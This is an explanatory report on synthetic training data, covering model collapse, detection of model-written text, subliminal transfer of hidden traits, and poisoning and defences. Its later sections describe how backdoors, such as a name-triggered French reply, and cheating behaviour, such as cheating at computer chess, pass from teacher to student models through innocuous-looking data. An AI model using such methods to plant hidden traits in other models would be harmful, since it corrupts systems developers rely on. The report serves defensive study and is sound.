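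The noise in any one round pushes the fitted weights off course. For independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, and at least d + 2 examples, the expected squared error from one round of noise is

B = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the next model starts from weights that are already wrong and adds an error of the same expected size, B. After n rounds the expected error is n × B, which grows without limit.

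If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the training set in round n. The fitted weights are the average of what each batch would give alone, so the new noise shifts them by only 1/n as much. Squaring that shift gives 1/n², and the total is

B × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ B × π²/6

The limit π²/6 is about 1.645, so the expected error never rises more than 64.5 percent above the first model's, however many rounds follow.

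The table compares the methods, with the first model's error set at 1. In the middle column, the training set grows but contains only the latest model's output.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever-larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The values in the middle column grow very slowly but without limit. To keep the error bounded, a synthetic set would have to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same requirement from earlier work on other models, and argues that a filter could remove this requirement by selecting samples that pull each estimate back towards the truth. The filter needs a labelled set of good samples to learn from, and the experiments begin with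 data from a normal distribution. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, also finds that collapse occurs in regression and normal distributions unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data remains in use.

The error stays bounded even though only 1 percent of the answers are real by the hundredth round of accumulation. However, the proof depends on the inputs staying real while only the answers are synthetic, whereas a language model that writes whole documents also determines which subjects appear in them. The proof also assumes that a straight-line relation is the right kind of model and that the computing budget can grow with the data.

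### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in earlier work: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of a previous model's quirks. Their bound rules out only unlimited growth in error. A model could stay within it and still have forgotten thousands of rare facts, if it predicted ordinary text well. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, returned to these conflicting definitions with other colleagues in a 2025 paper.

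*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than the error from training on the same amount of natural data. If the regression above had received fresh human answers in every round, its expected error after 100 rounds would be 0.01 on the table's scale. With accumulated synthetic answers, the error is stable, but at 1.63 it is 163 times as large.

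Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue that even a small share of synthetic training data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Xie and Hu report the same finding in their review and add that larger models are more likely to amplify the problem.

Linear regression shows how a small share could have this effect. Let a fixed share p of the answers come from a faulty teacher whose weights have squared error E. With unlimited data, the student's weights settle at a mixture of the true ones and the teacher's, which leaves an error of

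p² × E

More data cannot reduce this error if the synthetic share stays the same. But at p = 1 percent, the error is only a ten-thousandth of the teacher's own, so in this simple case the student could become far better than its teacher before it stopped improving. Other kinds of model may stop improving sooner.

The guarantee for accumulation also has exceptions. Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir (2025) studied repeated maximum-likelihood estimation, the general method behind the bell-curve example. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites their work as showing that even accumulation needs certain regularity conditions to avoid collapse. Such conditions typically require a model's predictions to change smoothly as its parameters change. A large neural network may not meet them, so the evidence that accumulation works in language models comes mainly from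 experiments.

| Work | What each model trains on | Test for collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues (theory) | Only the previous model's output | Loss of rare cases, then of variance | Certain in the long run |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues (regression) | Original data plus all earlier outputs | Error that grows without limit | Does not occur |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Human data with a synthetic share | More data stops helping | Possible even with a small share |
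| Wu and colleagues | Output from several models and human sources | Much worse than with the same amount of human data | Depends on who learns from whom |

The results are compatible once the assumptions are clear. If a developer keeps old human text in the training data, a sudden breakdown is unlikely. Each new batch of text may still improve the model less than human writing would have, and the loss will be hardest to see in rare subjects.

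### Many models learning from one another

Most of this work follows a single model and its descendants, but developers train on text from several companies' models. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which an arrow runs from each source to each model that learns from it. In this network, human data is a source that never changes. A model that has stopped training is also a stable source, since its errors no longer grow.

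Researchers have proved that error stays under control if every model receives information from a reliable source, either directly or through other models. In one of their examples, a model that learns only from another model does not collapse, because its teacher learns from stable sources. This fits ordinary distillation, where a student model can do well after training entirely on synthetic answers from a good teacher.

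Another model in the same example has a stable source but still collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on itself. A good supplier therefore does not make up for a deteriorating one if the developer keeps using both. To apply this result, developers would need to know how their teacher models are trained, which most companies do not publish. The proofs cover regression and related statistical methods and assume that all the models are meant to learn the same thing, so they suggest what to look for in language models but do not guarantee the same outcome there.

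Synthetic data can also cause damage before training starts. Zhang and Chen studied pipelines that choose which variables to use, then fit a model to them. If a previous model supplied the answers, the selection step may discard a variable that matters, and later fitting cannot recover it. They showed this with a dataset of 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Accumulating data helped only if the true variables still ranked highest in the combined set, because a larger sample cannot correct a ranking that is wrong in the data.

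The warning is also relevant to language-model developers, although they select documents instead of variables. Olmo 3's quality classifier, for example, was trained partly on chatbot conversations. If such a classifier gives higher scores to text in the style of a model, filtering with it could remove unusual human writing even from a training set that has plenty of it.

### How much human text is enough

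A little human data can have a large effect. In the bell-curve example, suppose that in each round m of the n observations come from real people and the rest from the latest fitted curve. If m is a small part of n, the expected variance eventually settles at about

2m ÷ (2m + 1)

of its original value. One real observation per round preserves about two thirds of the variance, ten preserve 95 percent, and a hundred preserve 99.5 percent. The number of real observations matters here, and their share of the data hardly does.

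Preserving a language takes many more human-written examples than preserving a bell curve, which is defined by just its mean and spread. A thousand new news articles would help a model retain ordinary English but would give it no information about a rare disease that none of them mentioned. Each rare subject needs its own supply of human text. A model might therefore lose parts of medicine or a minority language even if the overall share of human text in its training data is large enough.

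This also makes it hard to state a single safe percentage. Shumailov and colleagues' 10 percent worked reasonably well for one small model and one collection of articles. Xie and Hu say the safe limit on synthetic data depends on the task. According to the research that Zhang and Chen review, it also depends on the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set. These studies examine when repeated training becomes unstable. The best mixture for a single round of training could be quite different.

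More than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining data were labelled synthetic, but these made up only about 1 percent of all the tokens the model had trained on by the end of that stage. Its developer trained it on most of the human text first, then used the synthetic text to teach particular skills. The 1 percent excludes any unlabelled model-written pages in the web crawl, which nobody counted.

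### Chosen synthetic data and unlabelled model text

Synthetic data that developers generate themselves carries different risks from model-written text collected in a web crawl. Developers know which model wrote their synthetic data and can choose the prompts. They can also check mathematical answers, run code, limit the data's share of the training set and delete a batch if it turns out badly. Even good filtering doesn't remove every risk, because a teacher model can pass on hidden traits through text that looks clean.

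Having a model rewrite a human document should also be safer than asking it for a new one from a short prompt. The rewritten version takes its subject and most of its facts from the human original. A model that invents a textbook chapter has only its own training to draw on and will tend to choose common examples. A model rewriting a page could also introduce common examples, but it would have to replace something already there.

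None of these controls exist for unlabelled text on the web. The developer doesn't know which model wrote a page, how much a person edited it, or whether that model was itself trained on synthetic text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their accumulation experiment "maximally pessimistic" because they assume that synthetic text is added to the web without control. The experiment is optimistic in one respect, since their models wrote stories of the same kind as the originals. Real websites may publish model-written text to attract clicks, and may publish far more of it on some subjects than on others.

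People also choose which model outputs to publish. Their choices could remove mistakes or favour popular claims over true ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effects of this selection to future work.

The web as a whole resembles accumulation more than replacement, because Common Crawl keeps its old archives. Olmo 3 drew on 104 of them. Human-written pages collected before ChatGPT remain available even if their authors delete them. A developer who trained only on the newest crawl to get current information would lose part of this protection. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that whoever collected text before models became common has a lasting advantage, though public archives give many developers the same advantage.

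### Measuring model text on the web

Pew Research Center's figure for signs of AI authorship, 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, depends on how often its detector is wrong. If the detector recognises a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and the true share of AI pages is p, the measured share is

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

so that

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a detector flags 35 percent of pages as AI-written, the true share depends on its error rates. The true share would be 27 percent if the detector caught 90 percent of AI pages but also flagged 15 percent of human ones, and 49 percent if it caught 70 percent and flagged only 1 percent. These error rates are illustrations and do not describe Pew's detector, but they show why a single measured percentage can be misleading. Pages that a person and a model wrote together are also hard to count because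 they don't clearly belong to either category.

The share of model-written text in a crawl also differs from the share in a training set. Duplicate removal and quality filters may remove a lot of low-quality generated text, while fluent model-written articles could pass more easily than human forum posts. A developer who wants to know the share in the training data has to measure it after filtering.

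### Detecting it

Most detectors that examine one document at a time rely on model-written text being unusually predictable to another language model. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) explains that DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how its probability changes, while Binoculars compares how predictable the text is to two closely related models. Watermarking is an alternative in which the generating model leaves a statistical signal in its choice of words, so it helps only with text from models whose operators use it.

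Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry, released in September 2026, to judge a whole collection of documents before training. It needs no access to the model that wrote them and no labelled examples of synthetic text. It measures three things:

- the variety of the vocabulary, which tends to shrink in synthetic text
- how quickly the frequency of short word sequences falls from common to rare ones, since synthetic text contains fewer rare sequences
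- how much three small language models disagree about a document's predictability, since they tend to disagree less about synthetic text

The program compares these measurements with those of a reference collection from before generative models became common. If f is the list of three measurements, μ their average in the reference collection and Σ a table of how they vary together, the score is

√[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

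The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a point is after allowing for the normal variation in each measurement and the correlations between measurements. A high score means that the collection looks unlike the reference text, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote the collection.

The published tests are very small. One used 36 collections of 20 documents each, built from eight clean sentences and six repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the collections by their share of artificial text with a correlation of 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Vocabulary alone did better, at 0.969, because the artificial text was crude. Fluent text from a good model would keep a wide vocabulary, so this test provides little evidence about detecting the material that developers most need to find.

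A harder test used real output from four small language models. When a model came from the same family as one of the three scoring models, the team left that family out of the scoring. A randomly chosen generated document then scored higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 82 to 96 percent of the time. However, there were only 12 documents of each kind per model, and repeating a test with different random choices changed the result by 5 to 15 percentage points. The most capable generator had 135 million parameters, far fewer than the models that produce most machine-written web text.

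False alarms are a particular risk with legal contracts, medical notes and computer code because their language is repetitive. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean text, SynthSentry flagged 21 percent of legal, clinical and encyclopaedic documents. Setting the threshold from a separate sample of clean text brought the rate in every category to between 4 and 7 percent. But the team generated all the "human" documents except the computer code from templates, so the test doesn't show how often SynthSentry would flag real contracts or medical notes.

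The team also tested whether removing suspicious text improves a model. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70 percent artificial, then fine-tuned a small model after removing different amounts of the highest-scoring text. The model retained seven or eight facts even when the team removed nothing, so the artificial text had done no measurable harm. When the team removed 75 percent, the model retained only five or six, because the filter had begun to delete the facts. The collection was so small that the model was probably trained on each fact many times, which would hide any benefit from cleaning.

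Computing time is another obstacle. The full method takes 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens on one ordinary processor core. At that rate, the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix would need about 22 to 42 million core-hours. Running the language models only on borderline documents cuts the time by about 62 percent, and specialised processors could reduce it much further, though Myakala and colleagues had none to test with.

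SynthSentry has not yet been compared with Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, nor tested on text from several generations of models trained on one another's output. It therefore cannot distinguish recursive contamination, the kind that collapse theory describes, from other synthetic text. It also assumes that nobody tries to avoid detection.

Models in the accumulation experiments trained on the whole mixture of human and synthetic data without labels, which suggests that developers can keep both without telling them apart, though Myakala and colleagues argue otherwise. Developers need to detect synthetic text mainly to measure the human share or to choose which new pages to add. To preserve older human writing, they can rely on the archive's date, which is much harder to get wrong than a judgement about style.

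## How a model passes hidden traits and poison to models trained on its output

Developers usually judge synthetic data by reading samples or checking the answers. In 2025, researchers showed that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher's text even when the text has no visible connection to the trait, so these checks can miss it.

### A preference carried by numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, and asked it in many wordings to name its favourite animal.

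With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of the student's answers naming owls rose from about 12 percent to over 60 percent. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no such rise, so training on numbers alone did not cause it. The team repeated the test with a teacher that had become malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with under 1 percent for the controls.

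The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. A Qwen student, for instance, hardly changed after training on numbers generated by an OpenAI model. The numbers therefore do not seem to encode "owl" in a way that any model could learn.

### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some error L, such as its error at preferring owls. Its weights change by

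Δ = −η∇L

where η is the step size and ∇L the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, so with a squared-error loss and step size s the student's weights change by

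δ = s × JᵀJΔ

The resulting change in the student's own L is approximately

∇L · δ = −(s/η) × ‖JΔ‖²

which is never positive. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore also makes the student slightly better at preferring owls, unless the teacher's step left its outputs on those lists unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, the change in L can have either sign.

The theorem covers a single small training step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds. The effect it guarantees could also be too small to notice. It assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt.

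A small image network fits the theorem better. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test from the original work. The teacher and student start from the same random weights, and the teacher then learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student trains only to match three extra, meaningless outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, but it still learns to classify digits.

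### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect in language models to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a list with different numbers. When they left those positions out of training, the effect disappeared. They also found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and argued that the effect comes from the fine-tuning method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a table of weights W₀, the result is

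W = W₀ + c × BA

where c is a fixed scale, B and A are narrow tables, and a number called the rank sets how narrow. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. At rank 32, wolves appeared in 50.4 percent of answers, up from 8.9 percent before training. The rate was lower at smaller and larger ranks, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

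The system prompt mattered at least as much. A rank-8 student trained and tested with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers. The same student mentioned them in only 0.9 percent when tested with Qwen's default prompt.

Feng and colleagues found that Nief's team had compared ranks using a single learning rate, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's team tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time.

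More data closed most of that gap. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning strongly passed on the preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named owls 86 percent of the time after training on a million lists from an owl-loving teacher. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations rely on tens of thousands of separately generated examples.

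Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many trainable weights can memorise the lists. They think limits on training make memorising harder and favour a simpler change, such as adopting the teacher's preference. In support of this, a penalty on large weight changes raised the cat rate of a rank-128 student from 0 to 78 percent.

These results mean developers can't rely on full fine-tuning as a safeguard, especially with large synthetic datasets. But the results come from the learning rate that gave each student the strongest transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest error on text kept out of training. At those rates, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to low-rank students, while preferences for owls and dogs barely passed at any rank.

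Feng's team also kept the same system prompt for training and testing, so their results don't contradict the finding about mismatched prompts. Mismatched prompts may not protect real products much, because developers usually train and run a model with the same chat format. Nief and colleagues found that the format's standard markers could be enough shared context even when the system prompt was empty.

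### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher model's prompt works much like a steering vector and that the student model learns to reproduce that vector. The student models learned the vector in every case, even when their stated preferences did not change.

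*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that two Llama 3 students barely changed after training, yet the researchers could approximately reconstruct the teacher's prompt from the same data. A student's normal behavior therefore doesn't prove that its training data was free of the trait.

If students could only learn a steering vector, complicated traits might not pass to them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several such traits using Qwen models, always with the same base model for teacher and student.

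| Trait | Student's training data | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French if the question contains a woman's name | About 90,000 number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at computer chess | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

A control student trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers got 26.6 percent of the letter counts right, so general practice did not cause the improvement. The best steering vector the team found reached 48.8 percent. But it got none right when the correct count was above 10, the highest count in the teacher's training, while the teacher's own student got 11.1 percent of those right. Steering therefore seems to be an incomplete explanation, at least for skills.

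The French rule is a backdoor triggered by the woman's name, and the student learned it from data that contained no names and no French. However, both the French and the chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished text. When the team used only the text, it needed 4.5 million number lists to pass on the backdoor. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million lists, and by the end did so 8.5 percent of the time.

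A developer who downloads a dataset of finished answers normally gets only the text. One who runs an open-weight teacher can also record its probabilities, and Dubiński and colleagues describe this as realistic for distillation. They say their results prove that such transfer is possible, but they do not claim to know how often it happens in commercial training. Feng and colleagues report that how a teacher acquires its trait also matters. When they gave the teacher a preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt, 10,000 lists were enough to pass it on, even under full fine-tuning.

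A shared base model still mattered for transfer. In the letter-counting test, an Nvidia Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control, although the Nemotron student reached 80.9 percent when the team trained it directly on the task. Feng and colleagues found a small effect across model families. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before. A Qwen student trained on the same lists did so in 57 to 80 percent. Llama 3 models seem to pick up traits poorly even from numbers generated by Llama 3 models, so other families might be more susceptible.

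Hidden transfer of this kind is probably a minor risk for Olmo 3, whose teacher models came from other companies. It is a greater risk for a company that fine-tunes an open model on that model's own answers, or trains a new version of a model on text from an earlier version built on the same base.

### Ordinary answers cross between model families

Written answers can carry a preference much further than numbers can. In one test in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma teacher with a hidden liking for Ronald Reagan gave short answers to a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. The researchers removed answers that mentioned or hinted at Reagan, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. GPT-4.1 then named Reagan about 80 percent of the time when asked, in 50 different wordings, for its favourite in the relevant category. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers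 almost never did. The method also worked on Llama, Qwen and OLMo students, to varying degrees.

Having another model rewrite the answers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini reword every answer in the datasets for four targets, then trained two OpenAI models on the results. The average rate at which the students named the target fell from 58 to 36 percent. The researchers call the reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic, since GPT-4.1 Mini's rate for Reagan fell from 78 to 24 percent. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found paraphrasing unreliable for data that contains written reasoning and must stay useful for teaching the task.

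Faint clues in the answers' wording probably explain the transfer. One answer from a pro-British teacher began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and another listed "bin liners", which the rewriting model changed to "trash bags". A filter caught both, but subtler clues may have passed. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers from a pro-Catholic teacher. When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different model, a rank-1 student named Catholicism about half as often. They ran this test only once, but it suggests that much of the transfer came from meaning that a careful reader could notice.

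The attack also requires poisoning a large share of the training data. Unless stated otherwise, the poisoned teacher wrote every answer in the training set. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the poisoned share, and 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For simple backdoors, by contrast, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. A data vendor or the operator of a teacher model could supply such a large share, but someone posting comments on the web could not.

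### When synthetic data dilutes poison

Someone might poison a model with a standard attack, and another developer might later use it as a teacher. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They poisoned 2 percent of its fine-tuning data, asked it ordinary questions from public datasets, and counted how many of its answers contained the planted content.

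Very few of the poisoned models' answers contained the poison. The paper's text puts the share below 0.1 percent, but its tables show up to 1.1 percent for planted opinions and facts and up to 0.45 percent for backdoors. The models still usually misbehaved when the researchers asked about the planted subject or supplied the trigger. The poison did not spread because only 0.00 to 0.24 percent of the questions, depending on the subject and dataset, related to it.

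If a developer asks N questions, a share q of them touch the subject, and the teacher gives the planted answer to a share a of those, the expected number of poisoned answers is

N × q × a

Even a small percentage of poisoned answers can be a large number. Suppose a poisoned teacher had answered all 2.25 million of Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning prompts, 0.09 percent of the prompts touched the subject, and the teacher gave the planted answer every time. The student would then train on about 2,000 poisoned answers. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 examples were enough for a simple backdoor. With a rare trigger, however, probably none of the prompts would contain it, so there would be no poisoned answers.

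Liang and colleagues then put the poison inside otherwise normal answers on unrelated subjects. The model learned to insert it almost anywhere, and up to 88 percent of its answers to ordinary questions contained it. When the team disguised the insertions to read naturally, the figure was 14 to 58 percent for planted opinions and facts. Dilution doesn't protect against this kind of poison, but it should be easy to notice, for example when a model praises the same politician in answers about cooking.

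According to the abstract, the attack then worked about as well on the student models as on the poisoned teacher, but the main tables give only the teacher's behaviour and the share of contaminated text. Counting visible poison could also underestimate the danger when teacher and student share a base model, since the French backdoor passed through data that contained neither its trigger nor its effect.

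A clean model can also pass on poison when it rewrites text that an attacker has already poisoned. Graf and colleagues found that when a model rewrites poisoned web pages, claims about products often survive, but most triggers do not.

### Copied errors, opinions and blind spots

A teacher can also pass on mistakes that are visible in its output, because the student learns from wrong answers just as it does from right ones. Liang and colleagues planted, among other errors, the claim that the mathematical constant e is about 3.14, when it is about 2.72. The poisoned models repeated this in 84 to 100 percent of direct tests but in only 0.2 to 1.1 percent of their answers to general reasoning questions. A similar accidental error would probably also appear mainly in answers to questions about its subject, so a developer who read a few hundred answers could easily miss it.

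Wrong or poor answers can weaken a student. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade the 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model had written for Alpaca, the public set later used in *Phantom Transfer*. They kept about 9,000 pairs, and a student trained on those outperformed one trained on all 52,000. But GPT-4 judged the two students, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as ChatGPT.

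Opinions transfer less predictably. Draganov and colleagues used steering vectors to make a teacher openly favour a target, and left every reference to the target in the data. In most settings, students trained on this data named the target or something similar less than 20 percent of the time, which was less often than students trained on filtered answers from a prompted teacher. The researchers found this confusing.

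A student model can also learn to sound as confident as its teacher without learning what the teacher knows. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that the students had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. A student can therefore have gaps in its knowledge that its teacher does not, and its fluent answers make them harder to notice.

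Many students may learn from the same teacher. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 5 percent of questions and each of two students independently copies 90 percent of its wrong answers. Both students then give the same wrong answer on about 4 percent of questions. If their errors were instead unrelated and each student was wrong on 5 percent of questions, both would be wrong on only 0.25 percent. A developer who looks for errors by comparing the two students' answers would miss most of those that came from their teacher.

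## Checking data before training and models after it

A developer can look for faults in the data before training and in the model afterwards. Checking the data comes first because deleting a document is easy, whereas removing its effects from a finished model may mean retraining it. One check is rarely enough. In tests by Li and colleagues, defences built for one phase of fine-tuning seldom worked against attacks from another.

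### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a publisher releases the hash along with a dataset, users can recompute it after downloading and compare the two. To create a digital signature, the publisher also combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

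Hash checks catch changes made after publication, such as an expired domain's new owner serving different images or an intruder replacing a file on a hub. They take little computing time. At four bytes per token, the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix takes up about 24 terabytes, which one processor core hashing 500 megabytes a second would get through in about 13 hours. For datasets that are lists of links, the bigger drawback is lost data, because an image fails the check even if the website has only resized it.

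A valid signature proves that a file is unchanged since the holder of the key signed it, but not that the content was sound. A publisher can unknowingly collect poisoned pages and sign them with the rest of the dataset. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline signed the malicious version.

Developers can also sign a record of each processing step, listing the code version and the hashes of the input and output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signing datasets, model updates and model files, and tracking where data came from. After the Mercor breach, a customer that had hashed every delivery on arrival could have checked whether the vendor's copy had changed since, though such records would not have prevented the breach. The records also show which models used a dataset, which a developer needs to know if a supplier withdraws it.

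### Waiting before using new material

Waiting before using new data gives other people time to find faults in it. Wikipedia's volunteers make most of their reversals within an hour, so a snapshot limited to article versions that had stood for several days would leave out most vandalism. The waiting period that PyPI recommends for new software works the same way. Waiting also makes the data older and delays genuine corrections.

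Waiting before using crawled pages helps only if someone is checking them for malicious content in the meantime. A malicious comment on an abandoned blog can stay there for years. A developer could accept only pages that an earlier crawl had saved, but this rule would exclude every page at a new address, and those made up 38 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl. A patient attacker would also get around the rule by posting a month or two earlier.

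### Duplicates and poor-quality text

Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages to improve their models. This also removes some poison, but the benefit can be small. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted comments, the poison itself had little effect on the filters, which would have removed most of the pages even without it.

An attacker who writes whole documents can avoid duplicates. Hu and colleagues had a model generate poisoned prose on 500 topics in each of 20 technical domains, using 50 writing styles. That gives 500,000 combinations of topic and style, about the number of documents in their largest dose. A program that looks for near-identical pages would probably have found few among them.

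Yet all those documents contained the same command, with the same web address in it. A developer who counted how often unusual strings recur across unrelated pages might have noticed an unknown address in half a million documents. The check would also raise false alarms, because thousands of pages repeat the installation commands of popular software. It would be much less useful against 250 documents than against 500,000.

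### Classifiers that look for poison

A developer can train a classifier to recognise poisoned text directly. The difficulty is that poison is so rare. Suppose a training set has a billion clean documents and 10,000 poisoned ones, and the classifier catches 99 percent of the poison but wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean text. It finds 9,900 poisoned documents and misses 100. It also flags 10 million clean ones, so the share of flagged documents that are really poison is

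9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 10,000,000) = 0.00099

or about one in a thousand. For half the flagged documents to be poison, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 100,000.

In the experiment by Anthropic and its partners, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor reliably. The experiment tested only one attack, so it doesn't prove that 100 is a safe level, and some fine-tuning attacks needed fewer.

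Deleting everything the classifier flags might be acceptable, since developers already throw away most of what they crawl. But the 10 million clean documents lost would not be a random 1 percent. A classifier that looks for malicious commands will tend to flag security manuals, and a model trained without them may become worse at finding security holes. Reviewing the flagged documents by hand instead, at one a minute, would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people.

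A second classifier with the same error rates changes the numbers in one of two ways. The developer can delete a document if either classifier flags it, or only if both do. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are these:

| Rule for deleting a document | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents deleted | Poison among deleted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier flags it | 100 | 10 million | 1 in 1,011 |
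| Either of two flags it | 1 | 19.9 million | 1 in 1,991 |
| Both of two flag it | 199 | 100,000 | 1 in 11 |

Requiring both classifiers to agree makes human review practical but misses twice as much poison. Real classifiers are unlikely to be independent, because poison written as ordinary prose is hard for all of them to detect. They may also fall far short of 99 percent. Filtering gave only moderate protection against the poison that Wan and colleagues tested, and it did not stop the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*.

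### Limits on one source's share

A cap on how much text any one source may supply protects against someone who controls that source. The Pravda network published an estimated 3.6 million articles a year on around 150 websites. If a developer took at most 1,000 documents a year from each site, no more than about 150,000 could enter the training data, a cut of 96 percent. That should help if the network's influence depends on its share of the text, as seems likely for political claims that other pages contradict. The cap would not stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents, or an attacker who posts one comment on each of thousands of sites.

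Limiting the share of data that any one contributor can supply works better for purchased data. Rando and Tramèr's attack on ranked answers needed about 5 percent of the pairs to be poisoned, so if no worker could write more than 1 percent, at least five would have to cooperate. But direct preference optimisation was vulnerable at 0.5 percent, which one worker could supply without reaching the cap. To enforce the cap, the developer would also have to know who wrote each pair, which vendors usually don't disclose.

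Capping how much text each source can supply excludes some good text from large sources. Developers also have to decide what counts as one source. Nearly 79 percent of the Olmo 3 mix came through Common Crawl, but Common Crawl only collects what millions of other sites publish. It therefore makes more sense to cap the sites, or groups of sites with the same owner.

### Older human text and several teachers

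A dated store of text from before chatbots became common preserves the kind of human writing that limited the damage in the model-collapse experiments. Storage is cheap, but the text goes out of date and keeps any faults it had at the start. LAION had to remove more than 2,000 links from its image list after publication, so whoever keeps such a store needs a way to delete items and record the deletions.

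Using several teacher models reduces dependence on any one of them. This helps most when an attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, as it did for the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*. It helps less against simple backdoors, which depend more on the number of poisoned examples. In the earlier example, a poisoned teacher that answered every Olmo 3 Think prompt would have written about 2,000 poisoned answers. If five teachers shared the work equally, it would still write about 400, several times what the fine-tuning experiments needed.

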